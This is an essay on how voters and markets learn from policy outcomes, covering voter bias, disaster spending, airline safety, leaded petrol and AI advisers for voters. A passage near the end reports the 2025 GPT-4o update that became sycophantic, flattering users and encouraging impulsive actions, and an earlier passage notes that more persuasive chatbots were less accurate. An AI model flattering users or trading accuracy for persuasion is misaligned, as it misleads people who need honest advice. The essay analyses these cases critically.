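Ignorance among voters would do little damage if their mistakes were random. Suppose 10,000 of a million voters know which party is better and the rest toss a coin. The coin-tossers' votes for the two parties will usually differ by less than 2,000, so the informed 1% nearly always decide the election. But if the other 99% lean slightly the wrong way, by 51 to 49, they give the worse party a lead of nearly 20,000 votes, which is too many for the 10,000 informed voters to overcome.

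Caplan, an economist, argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors tend to go in the same direction. He compared ordinary Americans' and economists' answers to a 1996 survey about the economy, and found that the public was consistently more hostile to foreign trade and more pessimistic, even after he allowed for differences such as income and job security. He explained this by the same incentives that lead to rational ignorance. Voting on a comforting false belief about trade does the voter almost no harm, so he has no reason to give it up.

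Donald Wittman, who had defended democracy in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), replied that critics hold voters to a standard that shoppers would also fail. He also argued that political competition corrects mistakes, because when voters misunderstand a policy and suffer for it, a rival party can win votes by explaining the mistake. In his view, parties also build reputations that save voters from having to study every bill. Henry Farrell argues on Cato Unbound that doubts about voters can lead to greater interest in political parties and other go-betweens instead of a preference for markets, which have systematic information failures of their own.

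The blogger Peter (2005), in *Does democracy work?*, thought that Wittman would have won if voters' mistakes were random, but that they aren't. Someone who lives near a steel mill risks losing friends if he says that restrictions on imported steel are a bad idea, so he has a social reason to believe in them. This is a problem for Wittman's answer, because a rival party gains by correcting a mistake only if voters are glad to learn of it, and a candidate who tells a steel town that it is wrong about steel may lose. Caplan's evidence also has a weakness. The gap between the public's views and economists' views shows a systematic mistake by the public only where the economists are right, and economists can share mistakes of their own.

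A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much depends on the direction of the lean. Suppose that an odd number of people vote on a question with one right answer, that each is right with the same probability and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then the chance that more than half of them are, which follows from the binomial distribution:

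| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

In a large electorate, the majority is almost certain to be right if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is slightly more likely to be wrong. Complex causation can easily make voters more likely to be wrong. If fish die soon after a tenth factory opens, most people will blame that factory, whether or not it did more harm than the others, because they have all seen the same misleading evidence.

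Independence matters as much as accuracy. If 100 of the 1,001 voters who are right 51% of the time start copying one commentator, who is also right 51% of the time, each voter remains as accurate as before. But when the commentator is wrong, the other 901 voters almost never outvote the 100 who copy him, so the majority is right only about 51% of the time instead of 74%. A country with a few popular television channels may have far fewer independent opinions than voters.

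### Relief and preparedness

Natural disasters allow a fairly direct test of what voters reward, because governments don't cause them but do choose how to prepare and respond. Healy and Malhotra compared two kinds of American federal spending. Relief pays for losses after a disaster, such as farmers' ruined crops. Preparedness pays for measures such as flood control beforehand. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year.

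They matched these figures with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. Looking at changes within each county and allowing for national swings, they found that the president's party did better in a county that had received more relief money. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000.

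Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on preparedness. They estimated that the same increase loses about 0.2 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.1. Voters may have been indifferent to preparedness, but they almost certainly did not reward it as they rewarded relief. Yet preparedness was the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. The $7 is a rough average over past projects. The margin of error on the underlying estimate implies a range of about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent.

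Caplan welcomed an early version of the study. In *Disastrous Voting*, published on Bet On It, he described voters as co-conspirators in disasters that people had considered acts of God.

Healy and Malhotra tested possible explanations for why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests the problem isn't that they can't tell which president paid. They also didn't reward the largest projects more than others, so the problem doesn't seem to be that small projects escape notice. Voters did reward disaster relief paid to individuals, such as a cheque to a farmer, but not relief that paid for public goods, such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending also buys public goods, so voters may neglect it for the same reason.

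That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Few preparedness programmes pay individuals, so the estimate for those that do is far too imprecise to show whether voters would reward a government for paying them to strengthen their roofs, for example. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage and could not test whether voters fail to imagine the damage that a project prevented.

Later work in Europe found a similar pattern. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that natural disasters reduced the chances of French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans protected the towns' budgets when disaster struck, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, reports that after the German floods of 2021, incumbents who promised money for reconstruction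 gained votes, while a nationwide rise in support for the Green Party faded within weeks.

Voters say they care about prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. The respondents were not a random sample of the country, but majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

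Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors to the respondents and asked how likely they were to vote for each. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or for relief, and others had refused to. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. To check whether people act on such views, Gilens and colleagues found eleven comparable state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Of these, 82% passed, compared with 75% of similar measures on all subjects. With only eleven cases, this shows only that prevention is about as popular as other things on the ballot.

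The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted when they had to find out for themselves what the president had done, whereas the survey researchers told people exactly what each governor had done. The survey respondents cared about prevention, but voters in a real election usually don't know that any took place.

Politicians can then learn the wrong lesson from elections. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that state legislators think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. A legislator who has seen colleagues win votes with relief cheques but not with flood defences could easily come to that view. She would then spend little on flood defences and say little about what she did spend, so her voters would hear even less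 about prevention.

### When rational voters punish prevention

Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short, one of the survey's researchers, thinks voters are unlikely to punish officials for spending on prevention if the project is not wasteful, has the support of both parties and is clearly explained. But voters often cannot tell whether a project is wasteful, and this alone can prevent good policy.

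In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. The voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates.

A simplified example, not theirs, shows how this can happen. A seaside town would gain $10 million from a sea wall that costs $4 million. Most mayors are honest, but some would take a cut of any large building contract. The voters can see how much the mayor spends, but not how much of it goes into the wall. Suppose they expect an honest mayor to spend only $1 million. A mayor who proposes the full wall then looks corrupt, and they vote her out. Honest mayors therefore spend only $1 million, and corrupt ones do the same to keep their jobs. The voters know that their defences are too low, but they have no reason to dismiss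 a mayor who behaves as an honest one would.

Everyone in this town thinks ahead and knows the value of sea walls. An honest mayor could escape the trap if an independent auditor certified where the money went, or if a storm made the need obvious to everyone. After a storm, people can see the ruined houses for themselves, which may help explain why relief is politically safer.

It is unclear how often real voters reason this way. Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to rate the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief to prevention, and they rated it between a fair reason and a good one, below several others. People might still become suspicious of a particular mayor's dealings with a particular contractor. Either way, the model gives a reason not to treat every high re-election rate as a sign that voters are satisfied or inattentive.

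### Sharks, lotteries and leaflets

The most famous evidence that voters judge incumbents poorly comes from shark attacks that killed four people off the coast of New Jersey in July 1916. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared the state's counties in that November's presidential election and concluded that the attacks had reduced Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about three percentage points in the beach counties. A president can do little about sharks, so Achen and Bartels took this, together with similar findings on droughts and floods, to show that voters blindly punish incumbents for whatever has hurt them.

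Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history, compared county results in presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The effect in New Jersey also became smaller and less certain when they made other reasonable choices about the analysis. As with other single rare events, one summer in one state offers many possible comparisons, and some will show a drop in votes by chance.

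Even where voters do react to disasters, their reaction may be sensible, as Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018). A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 70% of mayors are competent and that a challenger has a 50% chance of being competent. In a year without a flood, voters learn nothing new and keep their mayor. When a flood comes, a town with a competent mayor suffers heavy damage 20% of the time, and a town with an incompetent one 80% of the time. After heavy damage, the chance that the mayor is competent falls to 37%, below the challenger's 50%, so rational voters replace her. Mayors therefore lose 38% of elections that follow a flood and none of the others.

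A flood gives voters a rare chance to see how well their town had prepared. A researcher who compared only flooded and dry towns would miss this and report that voters punish mayors for rain. This defence of voters fits many of the disasters that governments prepare for, but it is much weaker for shark attacks, which reveal almost nothing about a president.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of this ambiguity. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz reported three of them in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012). Participants received a series of payments from a computerised "allocator" and then chose whether to keep that allocator or take a new one. Some allocators were more generous on average than others, so participants should have judged theirs by all its payments. But they gave too much weight to recent payments if they learned of the choice only shortly before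 making it, or if they were reminded to consider recent performance. Whether they had won an unrelated lottery also influenced their choice.

The experiments show that people judge past performance badly even when the feedback is frequent, accurate and worth money to them. The allocator could represent a fund manager as easily as a president, and investors are prone to the same errors as voters, so the experiments are little help in comparing democracies with markets. If people do better as investors than as voters, it will be because they have more at stake, get more chances to choose or can use other people's judgement.

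*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence overall that giving voters information about their politicians' performance changed how they voted or whether they did. It reports the results of Metaketa I, a large set of coordinated trials. Independent teams planned seven randomised trials in six countries, including Benin, Mexico and Uganda, and gave the information to some voters. They agreed in advance how to combine the results, so that nobody could report only the favourable ones.

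A short leaflet or video close to an election is a weak treatment, so the result doesn't show that information never matters. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Berry and Howell in which voters punished school board members for falling test scores, but only when the media had put education in the news. They also cite Besley and Burgess, who found that politicians in India respond more strongly to crises where the media are more active. Unlike a single leaflet, months of newspaper coverage of the schools can show parents that other parents are angry too.

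Voters who know more can also end up with worse government, as Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita showed in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2014). Suppose voters are unsure how able their mayor is. She works hard because good results will raise their opinion of her. If a reliable report instead tells them in advance that she is far abler than any challenger, they can be confident of choosing the right mayor, but she has less reason to work hard because she will win whatever she does. Whether the town gains depends on which matters more, choosing an able mayor or motivating her to work hard. Researchers therefore can't measure the quality of a democracy by testing how much its voters know.

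### AI advisers for voters

Better access to information might still restore some of the feedback from policy to voters, and AI systems make information much easier to get. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, argues that large language models could replace party labels and newspaper endorsements, which voters have long used in place of detailed knowledge. Ross, a law professor, thinks these shortcuts have become less useful in the United States because partisan feeling now leads people to treat a party label as a mark of identity. A voter could use a language model to search the legislative record and learn how her representative's decisions affected the things she cares about. He adds that this will work only if people trust the system and the law protects the quality of its information.

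His article makes an argument without running a trial, but other researchers have run trials that bear on it, some of them in Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues reported that people who looked into political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. That is reassuring about accuracy, but it also means the chatbot taught them no more than a tool voters have had for decades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk to chatbots about political issues. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a campaign that builds a chatbot to win votes would have some reason to tolerate falsehoods.

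An AI adviser would help most with observation. A voter could ask what the mayor had spent on flood defences and get an answer in a minute, whereas most voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties probably never heard of the projects near them. Sometimes the adviser could also help with attribution. If the river rose to four metres last winter and the new wall is five metres high, the adviser can use maps to work out which streets would have flooded without it. The effect of the valve law is harder to work out because the adviser cannot observe the same country without the law, and there is a danger that it will give a confident answer anyway.

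If many voters used the same adviser, they would make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10,001 people who are each right 51% of the time, independently of one another, all begin to follow one AI system that is right 60% of the time. Each person is now right more often, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, down from 98%. Using several different systems would help if their mistakes were independent, but that is doubtful when developers train them on much the same text.

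Easier access to information does little to make voters care. If an adviser cuts ten hours of study to five minutes, the cost for a voter who values her time at $20 an hour falls from $200 to $1.67. That is still about 17,000 times her private stake in the vote, a hundredth of a cent. A public-spirited voter might well spend the five minutes, but she might have studied the issue even without the adviser.

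Ross's better answer to this problem is that most voters may not need to use the technology at all. A challenger who wants the mayor's job has a strong personal reason to find out whether she let the flood wall decay, and so does a journalist who wants a story. If AI makes it easy for them to search ten years of maintenance records, the mayor may repair the wall because she fears what they will find. This argument is close to Wittman's account of competition and has the same weakness, because a challenger gains from any charge that voters believe and can use the same tools to make a sound wall look neglected.

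Better information about a policy's results may not make it easier for voters to act on them. A voter who learns that a safety rule has failed may have to wait three years for an election, and if both parties support the rule, she can't vote against it even then.

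## What prices and profits teach, and what they leave out

The fourth premise of the argument for markets is that the links of the learning loop are stronger in markets than in democracies. It generalises from the case of the shopper whose washing machine flooded her kitchen, who didn't have to wait for an election. Two mechanisms support the premise: prices spread knowledge that somebody already has, and competition eliminates firms that do badly, even if nobody finds out why.

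### How a price spreads knowledge

In Hayek's example of a tin shortage, people adjust without learning what caused it. If the cause is a flooded mine, the adjustment might go like this:

1. The mine's customers offer other mines more money for tin.
2. The price rises for everyone who buys tin, including canners on other continents who have never heard of the mine.
3. Each canner responds using facts that only he knows. One has a warehouse full of glass jars, another can make do with a thinner coating, and a third has such a profitable order that he pays the higher price.
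4. The canner who switches to jars pushes up the price of glass, so other users of glass begin to economise too.

A central planner would find the third step the hardest to copy. Hayek pointed out that statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, so a planning board might know the total stock of jars and still not know that this canner had some to spare. He did not claim that the adjustments are perfect, and he accepted that prices work less well when they are rigid.

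Tin has a price because its owner can refuse to hand it over. If nobody owns a river, nobody can charge a factory for polluting it, so the price of the factory's solvent doesn't reflect the fish killed downstream. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Cato Unbound's *Democracy and the Never-Ending Challenge of Adjustment*, objects that arguments in Hayek's style expect prices to carry far more information than they can. He doesn't elaborate there, but harms that nobody has to pay for are a clear example.

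A government can sometimes create the missing price. In 1990 the United States Congress capped the power-plant pollution that causes acid rain and let the plants trade allowances to pollute. Say one plant can remove sulphur for $200 a tonne and another for $800, and each has to remove one more tonne. If the second pays the first $500 to remove its tonne too, each is $300 better off and the total pollution is the same. According to Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?*, the programme reduced acid rain by 30% and cost about 83% less than expected, with benefits around 40 times its costs. Some of the saving came from cheaper rail transport, which made low-sulphur coal more attractive, rather than from trading.

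Officials did not need to know any plant's costs for allowance trading to work. But the price of an allowance reflects only the cost of cleaning up. Congress had to decide how much pollution to permit, and it could not have learned from trades between power companies how many people the smoke was killing.

### Success without understanding

Competition between firms makes a stronger case for markets when causes are complex, because it can work even if nobody traces any cause. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms survive if they make profits, whatever the reasons for their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers who were lucky enough to pick it are still moving, though they may look wise. If someone moves the petrol stations to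 another road, different travellers will get through, even though none of them has changed direction.

The same process can spread a useful practice through an industry even if nobody knows why it works. Suppose a tenth of a city's bread comes from bakeries that let their dough rise overnight, and customers prefer this bread because of the slow rise, though neither they nor the bakers know that is the reason. If those bakeries grow by 5% a year and the others shrink by 5%, the overnight bakeries will make 45% of the bread after 20 years and 86% after 40.

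Imitation speeds this up. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms have in common, and that some copy it badly and improve on it by accident. He also explained why asking managers about their decisions can mislead economists. Every manager might truthfully say that he never cuts staff when wages rise. But after a wage rise, firms that happen to use less labour would have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm would still end up using less labour.

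Alchian noted that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals in this process, so an industry in which everyone is careless can stay careless. Long survival may also be luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner has lost his lead. By Alchian's account, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A chemical company's clean record over many decades may likewise be partly luck.

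Trial and error also doesn't reliably lead a single firm to the best practice. Alchian compared such a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it may have to climb down before it can reach a higher one. Callander's voters got stuck in much the same way. A market at least has many grasshoppers on different rocks, and the ones that start on the highest rock may take over. But if conditions change quickly, today's result is a poor guide to tomorrow's, and Alchian concluded that for the individual firm "trial and error becomes survival or death". The economist Sidney Winter later added that selection also needs firms to keep doing what made them successful. A bakery that prospers but changes its methods every week won't pass on anything useful.

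A practice can also spread in this way while doing great harm to people outside the firm. Suppose chemical plants without safety valves can charge less and so grow 3% a year faster than their rivals, but 1% of them explode each year and close for good. After ten years, about 90% of the plants without valves are still running, and each is 34% larger than a comparable plant with one. Their combined size has grown by more than a fifth relative to that of the plants with valves. The practice spreads even though an explosion ruins the owner, because the growth of the surviving plants outweighs the loss of the others and no one counts the harm to neighbours.

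### What a crash costs an airline

Airline safety is probably the best example of a market in which companies appear to learn from their mistakes. Passengers do not want to die, crashes are impossible to hide, and competing airlines often fly the same route. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) reports that deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, and argues that the industry has come to bear the costs of its accidents well.

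Economists have tried to measure what air disasters cost the companies involved by using event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with the price expected had the event not happened. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues review several in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*. One covered 138 disasters involving American carriers between 1962 and 2003, and found that within a trading day of the news the airline's shares fell by 2.8% on average and the aircraft maker's by 0.8%. An older study put the airline's fall at about 1.5%. But of 783 accidents and incidents in another study, only 2% or 3% were serious enough to do any financial damage.

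A 2.8% fall in share price after a fatal crash may be a weaker incentive than it sounds. For an airline worth $10 billion, it comes to $280 million. If a new maintenance programme would cut the yearly chance of a fatal crash from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it would save shareholders an average of $1.4 million a year. If such a crash would kill 150 people, and a life is valued at $10 million (somewhat less than American transport officials assume), the lives saved would be worth an average of $7.5 million a year. An airline that cared only about its share price would reject the programme if it cost $2 million a year.

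Actual estimates are consistent with this. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, note that insurance covers most of the direct costs of an accident but not the loss of customers. They found little or no drop in demand after crashes while the American government still controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs of one after the controls ended. The airline's market value did fall, but the loss was small compared with the total harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall as $4.5 million, alongside a temporary loss of demand worth about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The $40 million figure is the less certain of the two because the evidence for any loss of demand was weak.

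Investors may not be judging safety at all. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, agree that airline shares move a lot after accidents, but attribute this to people treating them as short-term investments. They conclude that the losses don't directly motivate airlines to be safer. Another study that Akyildirim and colleagues cite found that an average air disaster reduced the stock market's total value by more than $60 billion, although the real economic loss was at most $1 billion, and that prices recovered within days. In their own sample of 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019, Akyildirim and colleagues found that the airline's share price became much more volatile after a crash, especially if many people had died, but settled within sixty days.

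So crashes do cost airlines money, and the money arrives quickly. But these losses look too small to explain a fifty-fold improvement by themselves.

### Who found out why planes crashed

A passenger can learn almost nothing from fifty safe landings about how careless an airline is, and even a crash shows her only that something went wrong. Someone else has to find the cause, and the history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how important that is.

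In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba and killed all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets at once. The feedback was clear, and both the airline and the manufacturer, de Havilland, had strong reasons to act on it. Engineers suspected a fire, among other possible causes, and made dozens of changes to the aircraft. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21.

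The British government then withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly. Scientists at a government laboratory in Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin split. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the metal is strained. The public inquiry published the investigators' findings, so Boeing and Douglas could use them in their own jets, and de Havilland never recovered its lead.

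The causes of accidents are easy to get wrong even decades later. Nielsen first attributed the Comet accidents to square windows, then added a correction after a reader explained that this was a common misreading of the accident report.

Competition helped make flying safer, because airlines wanted safe aircraft and manufacturers had to supply them. But de Havilland's financial losses couldn't reveal the cracks in its aircraft, and a company that finds a fault in its own aircraft would often prefer to keep it from its rivals. Knowledge of why planes crash is a public good, so governments have good reason to pay for it.

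The Boeing 737 MAX is a similar case. Nielsen thinks the billions of dollars Boeing lost over it show the system working. But Boeing's share price reached a record high in early March 2019, about four months after a 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Days later another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Much of Boeing's loss came from the grounding, because it couldn't deliver new planes and had to compensate airlines that couldn't fly the ones they had. The market made the regulators' decision very expensive for Boeing, but investors had not reached the same decision on their own after the first crash.

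No country has tested how safe an industry would be with and without safety regulators. The closest case is the deregulation of American airlines in 1978. The government gave up control of fares and routes, airlines began to compete hard on price, and the accident rate kept falling. This is good evidence that price competition doesn't have to make flying more dangerous. But the government kept its safety rules and accident investigators, so the case is weak evidence of what competition would achieve without them.

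Nielsen also asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could do anything. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it. Nielsen takes the small size of this improvement as a sign of how much safety the industry already supplies. The answer also shows that the market provides as much safety as passengers will put up with, which is reasonable when they are the ones taking the risk.

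### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Buyers of some goods never find out that they made a mistake, even when they bear its whole cost. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver can't tell whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

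Dentists offer a good test, because researchers can send them a patient whose teeth are known to be fine. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent such a patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28% recommended treatment he didn't need. These dentists had plenty of competitors, but a patient who gets an unnecessary filling has no toothache afterwards and may well recommend the dentist to his friends.

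Profit then no longer follows quality, so the selection of firms that Alchian described works badly. An honest dentist earns less from the same patient than a dishonest one. Reputation helps when people eventually discover who treated them well, but as Brookings notes, it may not be enough when harm appears after a long delay or is hard to trace. If a medicine raises the risk of heart disease after ten years, its buyers can't find this out by taking it, and even a doctor with hundreds of patients might not notice. Governments therefore require trials before they allow a drug on the market.

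### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol harmed people who neither made nor bought it, and the harm was slow to appear and hard to trace to its cause. Its makers sold it for most of a century. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that less than a teaspoon of tetraethyl lead per gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking is a rattle that occurs when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and preventing it allowed manufacturers to build more powerful and efficient engines. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but refiners needed far more of it, and General Motors could not patent it. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company, Ethyl, to sell the lead additive. Both companies profited from it for decades, as did DuPont, which manufactured it.

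People had known since ancient times that lead is poisonous. In 1922, before leaded gasoline first went on sale, government health scientists warned that lead from exhaust pipes might endanger the public. Early the next year, Midgley had to take time off to recover from lead poisoning. Then, in October 1924, fumes at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey killed five workers and made dozens more ill.

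The response to those deaths was quick. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol, Ethyl suspended sales in 1925, and manufacturers made production safer. It was clear which substance had killed the workers, and newspapers reported it.

The danger to the public was much harder to see. A government committee examined about 250 men in Ohio, many of whom had driven on leaded petrol or worked with it, though none for as long as three years. In January 1926 it reported that it had no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure or wider use, and asked for more research. Congress didn't pay for any, and Ethyl resumed sales. For the next four decades, most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati. Its director, Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical adviser, argued that some lead in the body was natural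 and that nobody had shown harm to the public at ordinary levels.

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a scientist who was trying to measure the age of the Earth. He needed rock samples free of modern lead, and found that it contaminated almost everything. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, so the level Kehoe had taken for normal was the result of pollution.

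Leaded petrol began to disappear in the United States partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers adopted to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970's limits on other pollutants. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed petrol without lead. The government required large petrol stations to sell it from 1974 and also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect health. Ethyl fought the order in court and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in leaded petrol use. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

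Children suffered most, because lead damages the developing brain. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 each. Their estimate covers lead from all sources, but petrol was the main one for much of the period.

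No parent could have noticed a loss of two or three IQ points in their own child, let alone traced it to leaded petrol. Drivers, however, could hear within seconds that the lead had stopped their engines knocking. Customer feedback was therefore quick and clear, but all of it favoured lead.

Better information alone would not have been enough to end the use of leaded petrol. Like each of the million drivers whose smoke harms a city, a driver who knew everything about lead had little reason to stop using it on his own. He might have supported a ban and still kept buying leaded petrol until the ban took effect.

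Government was slow to act on leaded petrol, however. Public officials heard the warnings in 1922, approved the product in 1926 and then did little for more than forty years. In other countries, sellers found officials willing to help them. In 2010 Innospec, the last large producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in a British court to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials so that it could keep selling the additive there. Still, the eventual remedy was a legal limit, based on research that customers had no reason to pay for.

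### When customers reward the wrong thing

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when consumers bear the harm from unsafe products "immediately and legibly", as with airlines. He thinks they supply it poorly when long delays hide the harm, or when it falls on third parties or on everyone together, as with leaded petrol.

| Product | Does the user bear the cost? | Is the cost quick and easy to see? |
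|---|---|---|
| Toaster that gives shocks | Yes | Yes |
| Cigarettes | Mostly | No |
| Smoke from a neighbour's bonfire | No | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Only a little | No |

The test explains why different products need different remedies. Cigarettes mainly harm the people who smoke them, so information can do a lot to reduce the harm. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the government's report on smoking and lung cancer, and about 11% do today. Taxes, bans on smoking indoors and limits on advertising also contributed to the fall. Information does much less to reduce the harm from the bonfire, because the neighbour already knows about the smoke.

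Airlines fit the test less well than Nielsen suggests. Passengers can easily see a crash but not the risk of one, and they understand why planes crash only because investigators tell them. So whether a harm is "legible" depends partly on institutions outside the market.

The test also leaves out cases in which users respond quickly to a product but like what is wrong with it. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

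OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). During training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT. It believed that this change, together with others, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

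By the standards of the five links, a thumbs-up is very strong feedback because it is fast, clear and easy to trace to the answer that earned it. But feedback is correct only if it rewards the result that people want, and these clicks rewarded a pleasant conversation when many users needed honest advice. Someone who asks whether to leave her job and is told that her plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up at once and learn only a year later that the plan was not brilliant. The advice is a credence good until she can tell whether it was good. Strengthening weak feedback can therefore do harm if it points in the wrong direction, as it did for the physician who spread typhoid while testing for it.

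The clicks were not purchases, and OpenAI chose how much weight to give them, but any company that competes for users has a reason to care about what pleases them. Users also helped to correct the mistake by posting the silliest examples of flattery online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. This worked because the flattery was blatant. A model that flattered a little more subtly might have received the same approving clicks without the ridicule.

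### Should slow institutions steer fast ones?

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that people vote to influence results, has made a more general argument against letting governments control markets. In a June 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he describes the world as made up of evolving systems, such as firms, political parties, cultures and nations, that influence one another. Each has some "adaption power", meaning how fast it can find and adopt better alternatives. A supermarket chain can try new layouts in ten shops this month and copy the best one next month, while a law on opening hours may stay the same for forty years.

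Hanson argues that if systems influenced one another equally, the fast adapters would come to drive the slow ones, and the whole would adapt better. But governments adapt slowly and have great power over firms, and people condemn firms' influence over governments as corruption. He thinks this arrangement has historical causes. Empires that could tax and conscript without interference won wars, and courts settled disputes better if the disputants couldn't sway them. Wars also encouraged rulers to merge local cultures into national ones, and people who felt part of one nation then wanted to regulate each other's behaviour. On this account, excessive regulation is a side effect of institutions that developed for other purposes. Hanson believes most individual regulations are worse than the private arrangements that would replace them.

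The argument depends on what the fast system adapts to. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asks "adaptive toward what, and for whom?" and observes that a fire is well adapted to spreading. Ethyl was very good at adapting in ways that helped it sell lead. It made its factories safer when workers died, paid for research that reassured the public, and found new customers abroad as old ones disappeared. A firm that adapts faster than its regulator will do more good if its profits come from serving people well, but more harm if they come from passing costs to others.

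Hanson's history also suggests a reason for the unequal influence. If courts work better when the parties can't sway the judge, inspections probably work better when owners can't sway the inspector. If an owner could influence the inspector as easily as the inspector can influence him, changing the inspection would often be cheaper than fixing the plant. The bribes in Indonesia were an example of a fast adapter influencing a slow one.

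The acid rain programme shows that a slow institution can steer fast ones without replacing them. Congress set a limit on emissions after years of argument, and power companies then searched for the cheapest ways to meet it. In terms of Alchian's travellers, the law moved the petrol to another road by changing which choices were profitable, but it left companies to decide how to cut emissions.

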